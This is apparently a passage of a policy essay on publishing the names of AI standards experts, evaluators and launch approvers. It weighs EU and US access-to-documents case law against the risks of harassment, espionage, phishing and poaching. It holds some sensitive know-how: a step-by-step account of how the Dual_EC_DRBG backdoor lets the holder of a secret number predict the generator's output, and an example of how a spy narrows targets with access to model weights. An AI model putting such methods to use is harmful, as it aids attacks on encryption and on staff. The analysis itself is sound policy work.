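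The Czech courts asked whether these names were information about the companies, which the GDPR does not protect. The Court of Justice held that they were personal data, even if they were disclosed only to show who could act for the company.

Czech case law also required the ministry to inform and consult the signatories before releasing their names. The ministry said this was impossible because the signatories worked in China and the UK and it did not know their addresses. The Court allowed countries to require consultation, since it gives people a chance to explain how disclosure would affect them. But an authority that cannot reach someone may not automatically refuse to release the name. It still has to weigh that person's privacy against the public's right of access.

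Lack of consent does not by itself justify withholding a person's name. In the Bavarian Lager case, the Commission could withhold the names of three people it had failed to contact, but only because the company had given no good reason for wanting them. People who are consulted cannot veto disclosure either.

### What a requester must show

Since 2018, EU law has required anyone who requests names from an EU institution to establish that the names are necessary "for a specific purpose in the public interest". A journalist who wants to know who advised the Commission on an AI safety rule should explain what she hopes to find out, such as whether the advisers had a financial interest in the rule. A general appeal to openness will probably fail, although her purpose need not be unique to her.

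She should then explain why less information would not be enough, because EU judges ask whether a less intrusive measure would work equally well. If she wants to know how many advisers came from large companies, a list of employers should be enough. If she suspects that some of them hid their interests, she needs names, because she cannot check an anonymous statement against company registers or past employment. A study like the one in the ClientEarth case would help, though the General Court's judgment in *Courtois* suggests that she may not need evidence against individuals.

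The institution has to justify a refusal only after the person requesting the names has made her case. It must then consider whether disclosure might harm the advisers. If it has no reason to expect harm, it must release the names. Otherwise it must weigh the harm against her purpose and show that it has done so.

### The abortion-pill reviewers

American law has a stronger presumption in favour of disclosure. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a federal agency must justify withholding a document. Exemption 6 covers files whose release would be a "clearly unwarranted" invasion of privacy. According to the US Department of Justice (2014), the agency must balance the privacy interest against any public interest in the information. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 6* notes that the threat to privacy must also be more than a possibility.

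Even so, in *Jud Watch Inc v. FDA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court, allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to withhold names. The FDA had approved mifepristone, a drug for ending early pregnancies, in September 2000. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, asked for all the agency's documents about the drug. The FDA released more than 9,000 pages but removed the names of staff and outsiders who had worked on the approval, along with the addresses of companies that helped make the drug.

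The FDA had specific evidence of danger. Affidavits described abortion clinic bombings and websites that urged readers to find out where manufacturers made the drug and kidnap or kill the employees. The court held that this risk extended to everyone associated with the drug, so the FDA did not have to justify withholding each name separately.

Judicial Watch argued that the public needed the names because the drug might be dangerous to women. The judges called this a "non sequitur", since nobody can learn about a drug's side effects from a reviewer's name. They found no relevant public interest to weigh against the danger of harassment or violence, so the FDA could withhold the names. The court sent the case back on other points because the FDA had described many of the withheld documents too vaguely.

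The American and European rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Names were useful to the vaccine petitioners, who wanted to investigate the negotiators' own interests, but not to Judicial Watch, which wanted to know about a drug. If Judicial Watch had produced evidence that several reviewers owned shares in the manufacturer, the court would have had a real public interest to weigh, though the threats were serious enough that the FDA might still have won.

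### The members of JTC 21

A request to the European Commission for the names of JTC 21's members may fail before anyone considers privacy, because the right of access covers only documents that an institution holds. In January 2025 the Commission wrote that it had access to the list of registered members, which is on the standards organisations' online platform. But the department that answered Corporate Europe Observatory's request later that year said it held no information about the membership. The Commission has since obtained some documents from the standards organisations for the European Ombudsman's inquiry, so it might now hold more documents relevant to a new request.

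The requester would have a fairly strong case on necessity. A harmonised standard, like EFSA's guidance, affects what companies must do, and outside experts influence its content. She could cite Gornet's interviews about colleagues from one company who sat in different national delegations. But CEN and CENELEC are private bodies and, unlike EFSA, do not pay the experts. A court might decide that an engineer who volunteers for a private committee can expect more privacy than a paid adviser to a public authority.

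Publishing experts' affiliations instead of their names would answer much of her question with less intrusion. "Seven experts work for this firm" is information about a company and normally falls outside the GDPR. An affiliation can become personal data if it points to one person, for instance when a list shows the employer of a country's only expert. Publishing it then needs a legal basis, but it still reveals less than a name that anyone can search for online.

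On present facts, the requester should probably get the affiliations, and she has a reasonable case for the names as well. Her case for the names would weaken if the committee published a reliable list of the experts' employers and the consultants' clients, and strengthen if there were evidence that experts had concealed their clients. Specific threats against some experts, such as those working on police facial recognition, could justify withholding their names but not everyone else's.

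CEN and CENELEC could publish experts' names without waiting for a request, either by asking for their consent or by relying on a legitimate interest in showing who influences their standards. Legislation would give them a firmer basis. Rantos points out that EU law already requires the European Medicines Agency to publish the names, qualifications and declared interests of its committee members. The stakeholder lists in the Commission's October 2026 proposal could give standards bodies a similar duty.

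### The testers of biological risks

Suppose a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report naming five people from an outside organisation who tested whether the developer's model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. A journalist asks for the report. The right of access applies because the AI Office holds the report, though other exceptions, such as public security, may cover the technical results.

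If the journalist says she needs the names because the model could be dangerous, she makes the same mistake as Judicial Watch, since she would learn about the danger from the test results, not the testers' names. Wanting to check whether the testers were independent is a better reason. But she could mostly establish that from the organisation's name, its funding from the developer and a statement about the testers' previous jobs.

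She could reply, as Rantos did, that outsiders cannot check an anonymous statement. This argument would be weaker here than in the vaccine case, where the negotiators were spending public money on behalf of governments, because these testers work for a private organisation. It would be stronger if the testers were AI Office officials whose results determined whether a model could stay on the market.

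The AI Office should therefore probably name the organisation and withhold the testers' names. Evidence that one of the testers had secretly owned shares in the developer could change this, at least for her. It might also change if the testers had already published the results under their own names, because releasing the names again would do little extra harm, even though they would still be personal data. If the organisation had only two people, naming it would effectively identify the testers, so the AI Office would have to consider their privacy first.

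### The officer who approved the release

For high-risk systems under the AI Act, legislators have already done much of the balancing between privacy and transparency. The provider is legally obliged to name the signatory in the declaration of conformity, so it cannot cite the GDPR as a reason to leave the name out. The signatory knows before she signs that she will be named. But someone else may have approved the launch, and the signatory's name on the declaration does not entitle anyone to that person's name.

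No such rule covers general-purpose models. The public has no right to a private company's internal records, and the AI Office may hold only a description of responsibilities by job title. If it did hold the approver's name, a requester would need a specific purpose to obtain it, such as checking whether the officer received a bonus for launching on time, or whether the supposedly independent risk officer also ran the product team. Wanting to know who was to blame would probably not be enough.

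Seniority should make disclosure easier to justify. A vice-president who makes decisions affecting millions of people can expect more public scrutiny than a laboratory technician, and the company may already show her name and photograph on its website. But EU case law only partly supports this. *L.H.* protects the names of people who represent companies, and Rantos's point about technical staff means that a junior role does not always justify secrecy. A person's actions matter more than her title, since a junior signatory may not have made the decision.

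A company could normally publish a senior approver's name voluntarily on the basis of legitimate interests, if it told her first and considered any objection. It would need a stronger reason to name a junior signatory, and publishing her job title instead might be enough. A credible threat against either of them could justify giving that person's name only to a regulator.

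## Security risks of publishing names

People who object on security grounds to naming AI staff often have different dangers in mind. Someone could attack or harass a person on a published list, or a foreign government could try to recruit or bribe her. A hacker could send her a deceptive message, and a rival company could hire her away. Each of these actors needs different information about her, and her name is only part of it.

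### Violence and harassment

The FDA could keep its reviewers' names secret because it had evidence of bombings and specific threats. AI companies now have some similar evidence, though the worst incident involved a chief executive.

Federal prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old Texas man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. He then allegedly tried to break the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses that were purportedly theirs (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

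The man faces state and federal charges and has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

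Less prominent staff have received threats too. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) reports that San Francisco police responded several times in the first half of 2026 to threats against employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Some people had applied for jobs at the companies, in some cases perhaps under false names, before threatening executives and employees. Liferaft, a firm that monitors the web for corporate clients, counted seven times as many threats against AI executives and data centres in May as in late February. Liferaft sells protection against such threats, and its count doesn't show how many were serious.

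In November 2025, after a threat against its San Francisco offices, OpenAI advised employees to take off their badges when they left the building and not to wear the company's logo, according to *WIRED*.

A foreign government may also harass ordinary employees to put pressure on their company. In November 2026 a US grand jury indicted a Russian man for stalking employees of Palantir, a software and defence company, and for acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors said the operation was a response to Palantir's help for Ukraine (The Moscow Times, 2026, *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as 'Foreign Agent'*). Those involved allegedly compiled dossiers on employees and their families, and pursued one woman for nearly 30 miles until she found a police car (Martin, 2026, *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*). The indicted man has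 been in federal custody since at least his first court appearance on 2 November (Maxwell, 2026, *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers*).

A violent attacker needs a reason to choose someone and a way to find her. A staff list contains no addresses, and the man accused of attacking Altman's home would have learned nothing from one, because Altman was already well known as the head of OpenAI. But if a company publishes the name of a tester unknown outside her field beside a model that someone blames for losing his job, it gives him a reason to look for her. Online harassment takes even less effort, since a distinctive name is often enough to find a person's accounts. For junior staff, online harassment is probably the harm that publishing a name alone does most to enable.

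### Espionage and bribery

A spy needs to know who has access to a secret, what might persuade that person to share it and how to approach them. Published names help the spy work out who has access if they are listed with roles. They don't reveal a person's debts or ambitions, or relatives whom a foreign government could threaten.

The best-known recent case began on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on 9 October. He had no authority to use the room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused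 of placing recording device*). Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model.

Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit the engineer for an AI venture, and that he was days away from fleeing to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say he had booked the trip more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for his paternity leave, and planned to return. ABC News reports both accounts in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations and has not been charged with espionage. A judge has set the trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

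In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI technology to a personal account while secretly working with two companies in China. His job gave him access to the files, so he did not need a list of colleagues to obtain them. Google would have benefited from knowing about his other affiliations.

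Spies also try to get jobs at AI companies. Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they joined (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles monitoring its own employees, and Meta keeps its most advanced AI laboratory in a building that other staff cannot enter.

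Some Chinese researchers face tighter limits. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Yet DeepSeek kept publishing its researchers' names, including in a long author list in *Nature* that September. The company was apparently less worried about foreigners learning who its researchers were than about what those researchers might say abroad.

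### Deceptive messages

Attackers can send deceptive messages to anyone who can log in to a valuable system, approve a payment or reset a colleague's password. They pretend to be someone the recipient trusts and ask her to open a file or enter her credentials. To write a believable message, they need more than her name, such as what she works on, who her manager is or what she is expecting to receive.

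A list of names sorted by team gives an impersonator much of the information they need. If it names the virology testers and their lead, an outsider can write to one of the testers pretending to be the lead. Detailed minutes can expose a standards committee to the same risk, because a false message about last week's vote is more convincing if it gets the result right.

Attackers have already targeted individual AI staff. In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint described a campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a suspected China-based group had posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and sent OpenAI staff malicious attachments. OpenAI said its filters had kept the messages out of corporate inboxes. It is unclear whether published author lists helped the senders choose their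 targets.

Organisations can do more to prevent this harm than to prevent the others. They can require a physical security key, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in, and staff can confirm unusual requests through a second channel. These precautions work whether or not outsiders know an employee's name. Relying on anonymity instead is risky because names can leak.

### Recruitment by rivals

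A contributor list is most useful to recruiters. They want to know who did the valuable work, which a list sorted by task largely shows. They can make job offers openly and can usually find contact details on professional profiles.

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, kept a list of the researchers he most wanted to hire. Author lists on research papers are an obvious source of names for such a list.

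Poaching harms the employer, but the employee may double her salary. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A company that keeps names secret to prevent poaching is protecting a commercial interest, which may be reasonable, but it should not describe this as protecting its employees.

Recruitment can still affect safety. An evaluation group with eight specialists might be unable to test the next model if a developer hired three of them. Someone trying to obtain secrets can also start with a job offer. But developers already know most of the good evaluators from working with them, so publishing the names would mainly help companies new to the field.

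### How much an official list adds

The relevant measure of any of these harms is how much worse it would be with the list than without it (the marginal-risk test). If an attacker has a 2% chance of success using what is already online and a 2.1% chance after publication, the list is responsible for only the extra 0.1 percentage points.

Many lists do fairly well on this test because the names can already be found elsewhere. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 apparent members of JTC 21, largely through LinkedIn, and Google and DeepSeek publish the names of their models' contributors. Spies use the same sources. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online. AI agents can now easily assemble scattered profiles, which further reduces what an official list would add.

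But an official list would add the most risk for experts who have a reason not to advertise their membership, and little for those who already do. JTC 21 has more than 300 experts, so more than half were missing from the campaign group's list. Some of them may have no interest in social media, while others may avoid it because of a stalker or a hostile government.

The main counter-argument is that a verified list is more useful to a spy than the same names scattered across the web. Professional profiles can be out of date or exaggerated, as Gornet's interviewees complained about some profiles in JTC 21, and they rarely show what someone has access to. A spy who relied on them could waste time or approach someone who would report him.

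Suppose three engineers at a company can copy a model's weights, and public profiles narrow the search to 60 people. A spy who approaches them in random order will try, on average, about 14 of the wrong people before reaching one of the three. If each wrong person has a 5% chance of reporting him, the chance that all 14 stay silent is 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49%. With a list of the three, he avoids this risk. The figures are invented, but they show why a list of who has access can be dangerous even when every name on it is easy to find.

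The bugging case gives this argument some support. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to a court filing, the accused engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. If the allegation is true, even an employee had to search for who would be in which meeting, and he found this without a public list, which outsiders could not have done.

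The names of people with access to secrets become more valuable to spies as companies improve their security. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many unrelated projects, so a spy could have approached almost any engineer. OpenAI says it now restricts access to sensitive work. When only a few people can reach a secret, the company also has to protect their identities.

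An officer who has to approve a launch can also come under pressure. Someone who wants to stop the launch might threaten her, and a competitor or a foreign government might want to influence her. These risks are a stronger reason to withhold her name before the decision than after it, although someone angry about the launch could still target her afterwards.

Whether a small marginal risk is acceptable depends on how severe the harm would be. Knowing who writes the rules may justify an extra one in 10,000 chance that someone harasses a committee member by email, but it probably does not justify the same extra chance that a terrorist group obtains instructions for growing a dangerous virus.

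### Four people with different exposure

| Person | Main danger | What is usually public | What an official list could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards committee member | Online abuse, or bribery over a clause | Often her membership | Confirmation that she is a member |
| Evaluator with hazardous test material | Espionage and deceptive messages | Her field, and sometimes her papers | Confirmation that she can open the material |
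| Engineer with access to model weights | Espionage and deceptive messages | Often her employer and speciality | A great deal, if it states her access |
| Well-known executive | Violence | Her name, role and appearance | Almost nothing |

The committee member has the least information worth stealing. Her drafts are confidential but would not help anyone build a weapon, and CEN and CENELEC will publish most of the text anyway. A company that wants to influence her can often do so legally, by hiring her as an employee or consultant. None of the incidents described above involved a standards expert, though one who works on police facial recognition might attract more hostility than one who works on event logs.

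The evaluator may be the most difficult case. She might keep questions and correct answers about growing viruses that would help someone trying to grow them. Few people have her skills, so her colleagues and readers of her papers may guess what she does. Her employer may be a small non-profit that cannot afford the protection OpenAI gives its offices. Publishing that her organisation tested the model adds little risk, but naming her as the person who holds the answers could add a lot.

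An engineer with access to a model's weights can do the most damage with a single act, because a copied model cannot be recalled. Her name may already appear among thousands on a technical report, where it reveals little. The danger comes from any detail that singles her out, such as a job title that mentions weight storage.

The executive is in the most physical danger but gains the least from secrecy, and companies protect such people with guards instead. According to Il Post, almost 40% of the main US technology companies disclosed spending on executive security in 2025, compared with about 27% four years earlier. A vice-president who approves a launch falls between the executive and the engineer. She has power over the release but may have neither a public reputation nor a bodyguard, and publishing her name could make her known to strangers for the first time.

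### The random-number generator with a possible back door

Secrecy about who influences a standard can itself make people less secure. If an intelligence agency or a company can shape the text without scrutiny, it can add a weakness that thousands of products then copy. The best-known allegation is that the US National Security Agency (NSA) put such a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four methods for generating random numbers in a standard that NIST published in 2006. Anyone who can predict the random numbers used in encryption can work out the secret keys.

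The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which are listed in the standard. Multiplying a point on the curve by a whole number gives another point, but finding the number from the two points is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. In each round it outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of *s*Q and uses the horizontal coordinate of *s*P as the next value of *s*.

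Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. She sees one output, which lacks 16 bits of the coordinate, and tries all 65,536 ways of filling them in. One of these gives her the point *s*Q. She multiplies it by *d* and gets *s*P, because *d* times *s*Q is the same as *s* times *d*Q. From *s*P she gets the generator's next secret and can predict everything it produces afterwards. Nobody without *d* can do this, so the generator looks sound to everyone else.

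Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, showed this publicly in 2007 but did not accuse anyone of having planned it. Two employees of the cryptography company Certicom had understood the problem by 2005, when they filed a patent application that described how to use such a relationship between the points deliberately.

In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. It quoted a memo in which the agency said it had become the standard's "sole editor". Three months later Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything.

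The NSA supplied the method. Whoever chose the points could have kept *d*, and the standard contained no proof that they had not. No one has publicly shown that the NSA has the number or used it. In 2015 the agency's former director of research said it was regrettable that the NSA had kept supporting the method after the 2007 discovery, but did not admit to a back door. The weakness was dangerous even if the NSA never had the number. Juniper, which makes network equipment, found unauthorised code in its firewalls in 2015, and researchers worked out that someone had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of the generator. This would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

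NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG in September 2013 and reopened the standard for comment. It dropped the method from a new draft in April 2014 and from the final revision in June 2015. An outside panel that reviewed the episode recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. NIST adopted a written policy on developing cryptographic standards in 2016, with transparency and balance among its principles. It still consults the NSA, as federal law requires.

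This case only partly supports publishing participants' names, though people sometimes cite it as an argument for doing so. The NSA's involvement was publicly known, and the 2006 standard thanked two NSA employees by name. The origin of the point Q was much harder to find out. In a 2004 email that NIST later released, one of its cryptographers asked a contributor where Q had come from. The contributor replied that the NSA had rejected another way of generating it and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. Publishing the NSA's explanation of how it chose Q, or its refusal to explain, would have warned other cryptographers before the standard came out. The payment to RSA is better evidence for disclosing interests, because customers who knew of it could have asked why the company preferred a slow generator with a known flaw.

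## Publishing part of the information

A company or committee that decides against publishing a full list of names can publish some facts about a person and withhold others, tell a regulator more than it tells the public, or wait until after a launch to publish a name. Other facts could give people much of the information they hope to get from names, such as who paid for a test, while exposing the person less.

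### What to reveal, to whom and when

Suppose a virologist from an outside organisation tests a model before its release. The developer could reveal her name, her employer, who funded the work, her role, her qualifications and what she concluded. Knowing her employer and funder helps outsiders judge her independence, and knowing her qualifications helps them judge whether she could do the job. Her role and conclusion show what she is responsible for. Her name lets outsiders check all of this against other records, but a stalker or a spy can also use it to target her.

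These facts can go to different audiences. The public might learn a participant's employer and funder, while a regulator also learns her name. Other participants are easily forgotten as an audience, but a member of JTC 21 may notice that a colleague has left a client out of her declaration, which a newspaper reader would struggle to spot.

A company can also choose whether to publish names at once, after a delay or only after an incident. Delay protects an approver from threats before the launch. It can also protect an evaluator, because spies have less reason to target her once her organisation has retired the test questions she held. Publishing names only after an incident exposes the fewest people, but someone has to decide what counts as an incident, and a developer with that power could avoid publishing by calling a near miss a routine fault.

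### Employers, roles and totals

A list of affiliations without names would have revealed that the seven colleagues sat in different national delegations. Such a list is less useful for consultants, whose employer may be a little-known firm. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2016) on its expert groups addresses this through the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists. A self-employed consultant who represents an interest must register there before joining a group, and the register requires people who lobby for clients to name those clients. When an organisation holds a seat, the Commission may publish the name of its representative but doesn't have to.

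Publishing roles shows how a company divides responsibility. But a job title can reveal too little, if 40 people are "safety reviewers", or too much, if only one person holds the post. The FDA seems to have faced the second problem with one of its reviews of mifepristone, the abortion drug, which Washington State filed in a court case. In the copy in the US Department of Justice's *Washington Supplemental Excerpts of Record* (2023), privacy redactions appear where one would expect the names of the reviewing units. Presumably the FDA thought that naming the units would point to the people in them.

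Totals reveal the least, but updating them can expose information about individuals. Suppose an evaluator reports that two of its five testers used to work for the developer. A month later it hires a sixth tester, names her on its website, and updates the total to three of six. Anyone who compares the reports can tell that she used to work for the developer. Publishing ranges or updating once a year would reduce this risk.

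Totals also need an outside checker, which JTC 21's survey of its own members apparently lacked. The checker could investigate a random sample instead of everyone. If 60 of 300 experts had misstated their affiliation, a random check of 30 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing all of them. If only 15 had done so, the chance would be about 1 in 5. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch widespread misreporting, but it can easily miss a few people who hide a client.

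### Public declarations of interest

The scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office publishes its members' names together with their declarations of interests, which list the jobs, investments and family ties that could affect their judgement. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may not work for an AI provider during their two-year term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare relevant interests of close relatives. The Commission published the full list of 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

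The Commission can appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf. The regulation's article on transparency requires the Commission to publish who is on the panel, but not who evaluated which model. The public can therefore examine everyone who might be chosen, but a spy would have to guess which member was. This protection is weak if few members are qualified to do the evaluation, for example if it requires virology and only three of the 60 know any. The article also has no exemption for members who receive threats, so an expert with a stalker might decide not to apply.

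The 2016 expert-group rules take a milder approach. The European Commission publishes the declarations of people appointed in a personal capacity, but uses technical measures to keep them out of search results. This precaution takes little effort. Someone who searches for an expert's name online should not find the declaration, though a journalist or anyone else who knows to check the register can still read it.

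The main weakness of declarations is that people write their own. In July 2024 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the European Commission ensures that its expert groups follow the transparency rules "in a meaningful way", according to the *Reply by the Commission on a request for information*. Opening an inquiry does not show that any declaration was false. But someone has to check declarations against company registers and past jobs, and outsiders can do this only if they have the names.

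### The FDA's consent rule

A US statute, available on the government's publishing site GovInfo, requires the file behind an FDA drug approval to name each agency officer or employee who took part in the decision and consents to be named. The FDA must publish the file within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. For other drugs, it must do so within 30 days of receiving a third request for the file.

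Many officials consent to being named. One FDA list, for a 2023 approval, has more than two dozen names, and another, from 2017, has seven. But the lists do not record how many people refused, so a reader cannot tell whether the seven were almost everyone involved or a small minority. The FDA could fix this by publishing the number of refusals.

In 2012 the FDA approved Korlym for patients with Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder. The agency's *Officer/Employee List* for the drug reads: "No Officers/Employees consented to be identified." The list gives no reason, but an obvious possible one is fear of violent opponents of abortion, since Korlym's active ingredient, mifepristone, is also used to end pregnancies. If so, the consent rule protected the staff as intended, but the public learned none of their names. People are probably most likely to refuse consent when a decision is controversial,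 which is also when outsiders most want to know who made it.

The anonymity was incomplete, because the agency's *Clinical Review* (2012) in the same file has the medical reviewer's name on its first page. An organisation that lets people withhold their names has to remove them from every document it releases, including from signatures and file properties. The FDA was more careful with the abortion pill itself, and removed certain employees' names that it would not ordinarily redact.

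The rest of the file may be more valuable than the names. It must include a summary of the scientific reviews, including disagreements within the review team and how the team resolved them. A director who disagrees with the summary must add a separate review. Managers may not alter a scientific review once it is final. These rules apply even if nobody consents to be named.

An AI developer could adopt the same rule for its test reports. The vice-president in the earlier example could still overrule the head of testing and launch on Thursday, but she could not rewrite the report. Readers would see both the recommendation and her reasons for rejecting it. The developer would have to remove hazardous details, much as the FDA removes trade secrets.

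### The Audit Directive's exemption

EU law makes auditors' names public by default but allows an exception for people in danger. Article 28 of the Audit Directive, in the March 2026 version on EUR-Lex (2026), requires the individual auditor to sign the audit report, even when she works for a firm. In exceptional cases, a member state may allow her signature to be withheld from the public if publishing it might create an imminent and significant threat to "the personal security of any person". The authorities that supervise auditors must know her name "in any event". Article 28a sets the same rule for people who check companies' sustainability reports.

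"Any person" is broad enough to cover an auditor's children as well as the auditor herself. The directive's 2014 amendments (text on EU Monitor) include a similar exemption for the public register of auditors. Without it, someone could look for the missing name among the firm's registered staff. The Korlym file is an example of a rule protecting a name in one document but not in the next.

The European Commission has used looser tests for its own experts. *Commission Decision of 31 May 2012* (2012), which set up a group on land transport security, lets members stay anonymous on request if publishing their names "could endanger" their security or integrity, or unduly harm their privacy. The 2016 expert-group rules require "compelling legitimate grounds", such as danger to security or integrity.

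The choice of test matters for AI staff because espionage is the main danger for an engineer with access to a model's weights and for an evaluator who holds hazardous test material. The audit wording probably would not cover the engineer, since a foreign agency that hopes to befriend her may not threaten anyone's personal security. The 2012 wording would probably cover both of them, but a company could use it to hide almost everyone. A reasonable compromise would list espionage beside violence as a ground for exemption, have someone other than the employer decide, and make the exemption expire unless the person renews it.

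The Audit Directive requires less openness about what happens after an audit goes wrong. Authorities can ban an auditor from signing reports for up to three years. They must publish their sanctions, but a member state may leave out personal data, and the EU-wide annual report contains only aggregated information. An investor might therefore know who signed a company's accounts without knowing that the authorities later banned that auditor, even though the ban is more useful than the signature for judging her record.

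### Matching information to its recipients

Most research on who should receive safety information concerns facts about models, but some of it also applies to information about people. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give details of how they train models only to governments, because competitors could exploit those details. Governments, independent experts and other developers that share their own information would all receive information about test results, incidents and safeguards. If a report could damage a company's reputation, experts and competitors might receive it without the company's name, but suitable government bodies would still be told the name.

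This resembles the audit exemption, though it protects companies' reputations rather than people's safety. The reciprocity rule could also be useful in standards committees. JTC 21 could let members see each other's employers and clients only after declaring their own, which would give them a reason to declare them.

For tests of biological risk, Kolt and colleagues suggest reporting the team's size, the types of participants and their skills. Their list does not include names. A government scientist who learned that a team had six members, including four virologists, could judge whether it was competent. The report would also need to cover funding and past jobs for her to judge whether the team was independent.

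Two of the paper's ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the lead author did the work there. A developer has an interest in reporting to selected recipients instead of the public, though that doesn't make the framework wrong. The paper lists its authors' employers, so readers can take this into account.

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposes making more of the information public, and doing so earlier. The paper starts from the safety commitments that 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The companies promised public transparency unless it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a disproportionate degree. They would still share the more sensitive details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

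Belfield suggests that a company disclose before training which internal groups and outside bodies will test the model, and what resources and how much time they will have. Outsiders could later compare the plan with what happened. If a company promised in January to give an outside group eight weeks, then reported in its June system card that the group had five days, anyone could see the difference without knowing any tester's name.

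Belfield thinks naming the outside bodies would add little or no risk, because so few exist that attackers can already guess which ones are involved, and companies usually name them in system cards afterwards. This argument is convincing for organisations but less so for individuals, since confirming who holds the test material would help a spy.

Belfield would have a company state publicly that its security measures, including those that concern staff, are sufficient, and give the details to the government. By the same logic, a company could state publicly that it vets everyone with access to a model's weights, and tell only the government who they are.

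### Whether a regulator can use the names

Several of these designs disclose more to a regulator than to the public. The public benefits only if the regulator checks the names for conflicts of interest and acts on what it finds. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving safety reports must be able to keep them secure, understand them, respond with enough staff and legal authority, and act impartially.

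A regulator with poor security could make matters worse, because its list of evaluators would be a better target than profiles scattered online. A regulator without technical knowledge might not recognise that a tester's former laboratory depended on the developer's funding. One that wants to attract AI companies to its country may prefer not to look for such ties.

The Audit Directive requires that people who do not practise as auditors run the supervising authority, although it may hire practitioners for specific tasks if they take no part in its decisions. Auditors must not be able to influence its funding. An inspector must wait at least three years after leaving a firm before reviewing that firm's work. The authority must also publish its work programmes and activity reports every year, so outsiders can at least see whether it is active.

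AI regulators would find the staffing rules harder to follow, since many people who understand the most capable models have recently worked for a developer or hope to. Members of the scientific panel may not have contracts with AI providers, which partly addresses this problem. But the ban ends with their term, so an expert could join a developer soon afterwards.

A regulator must also receive the names of the people responsible. New York's regulator will get only the names of contacts, and the AI Office may get only job titles. Unless they ask for more, neither could check whether the person who approved a launch had a bonus that depended on it.

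### Four cases

The table lists the minimum disclosure that would let an outsider check each person's independence or responsibility. None of these arrangements is currently law for AI.

| Person | What to publish, and when | Who knows her name | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant on a standards committee | Her employer and the clients with a stake in the standard, when she joins | Other members and the standards body | She may omit a client, and outsiders cannot investigate her |
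| External evaluator of biological risk | Her organisation, its funder, its access and time, the team's skills and its ties to the developer, with the results | The regulator | The public has to trust the regulator's check |
| Engineer on a training team | Her team's tasks, and an outside auditor's finding on whether the developer records who made safety decisions, at release | The developer, and an investigator after an incident | The developer writes the record and may leave things out |
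| Officer who approves a release | Her name and title, what she approved and who could overrule her, at launch | The public, or only the regulator if she is in danger | She may have had no real power to refuse |

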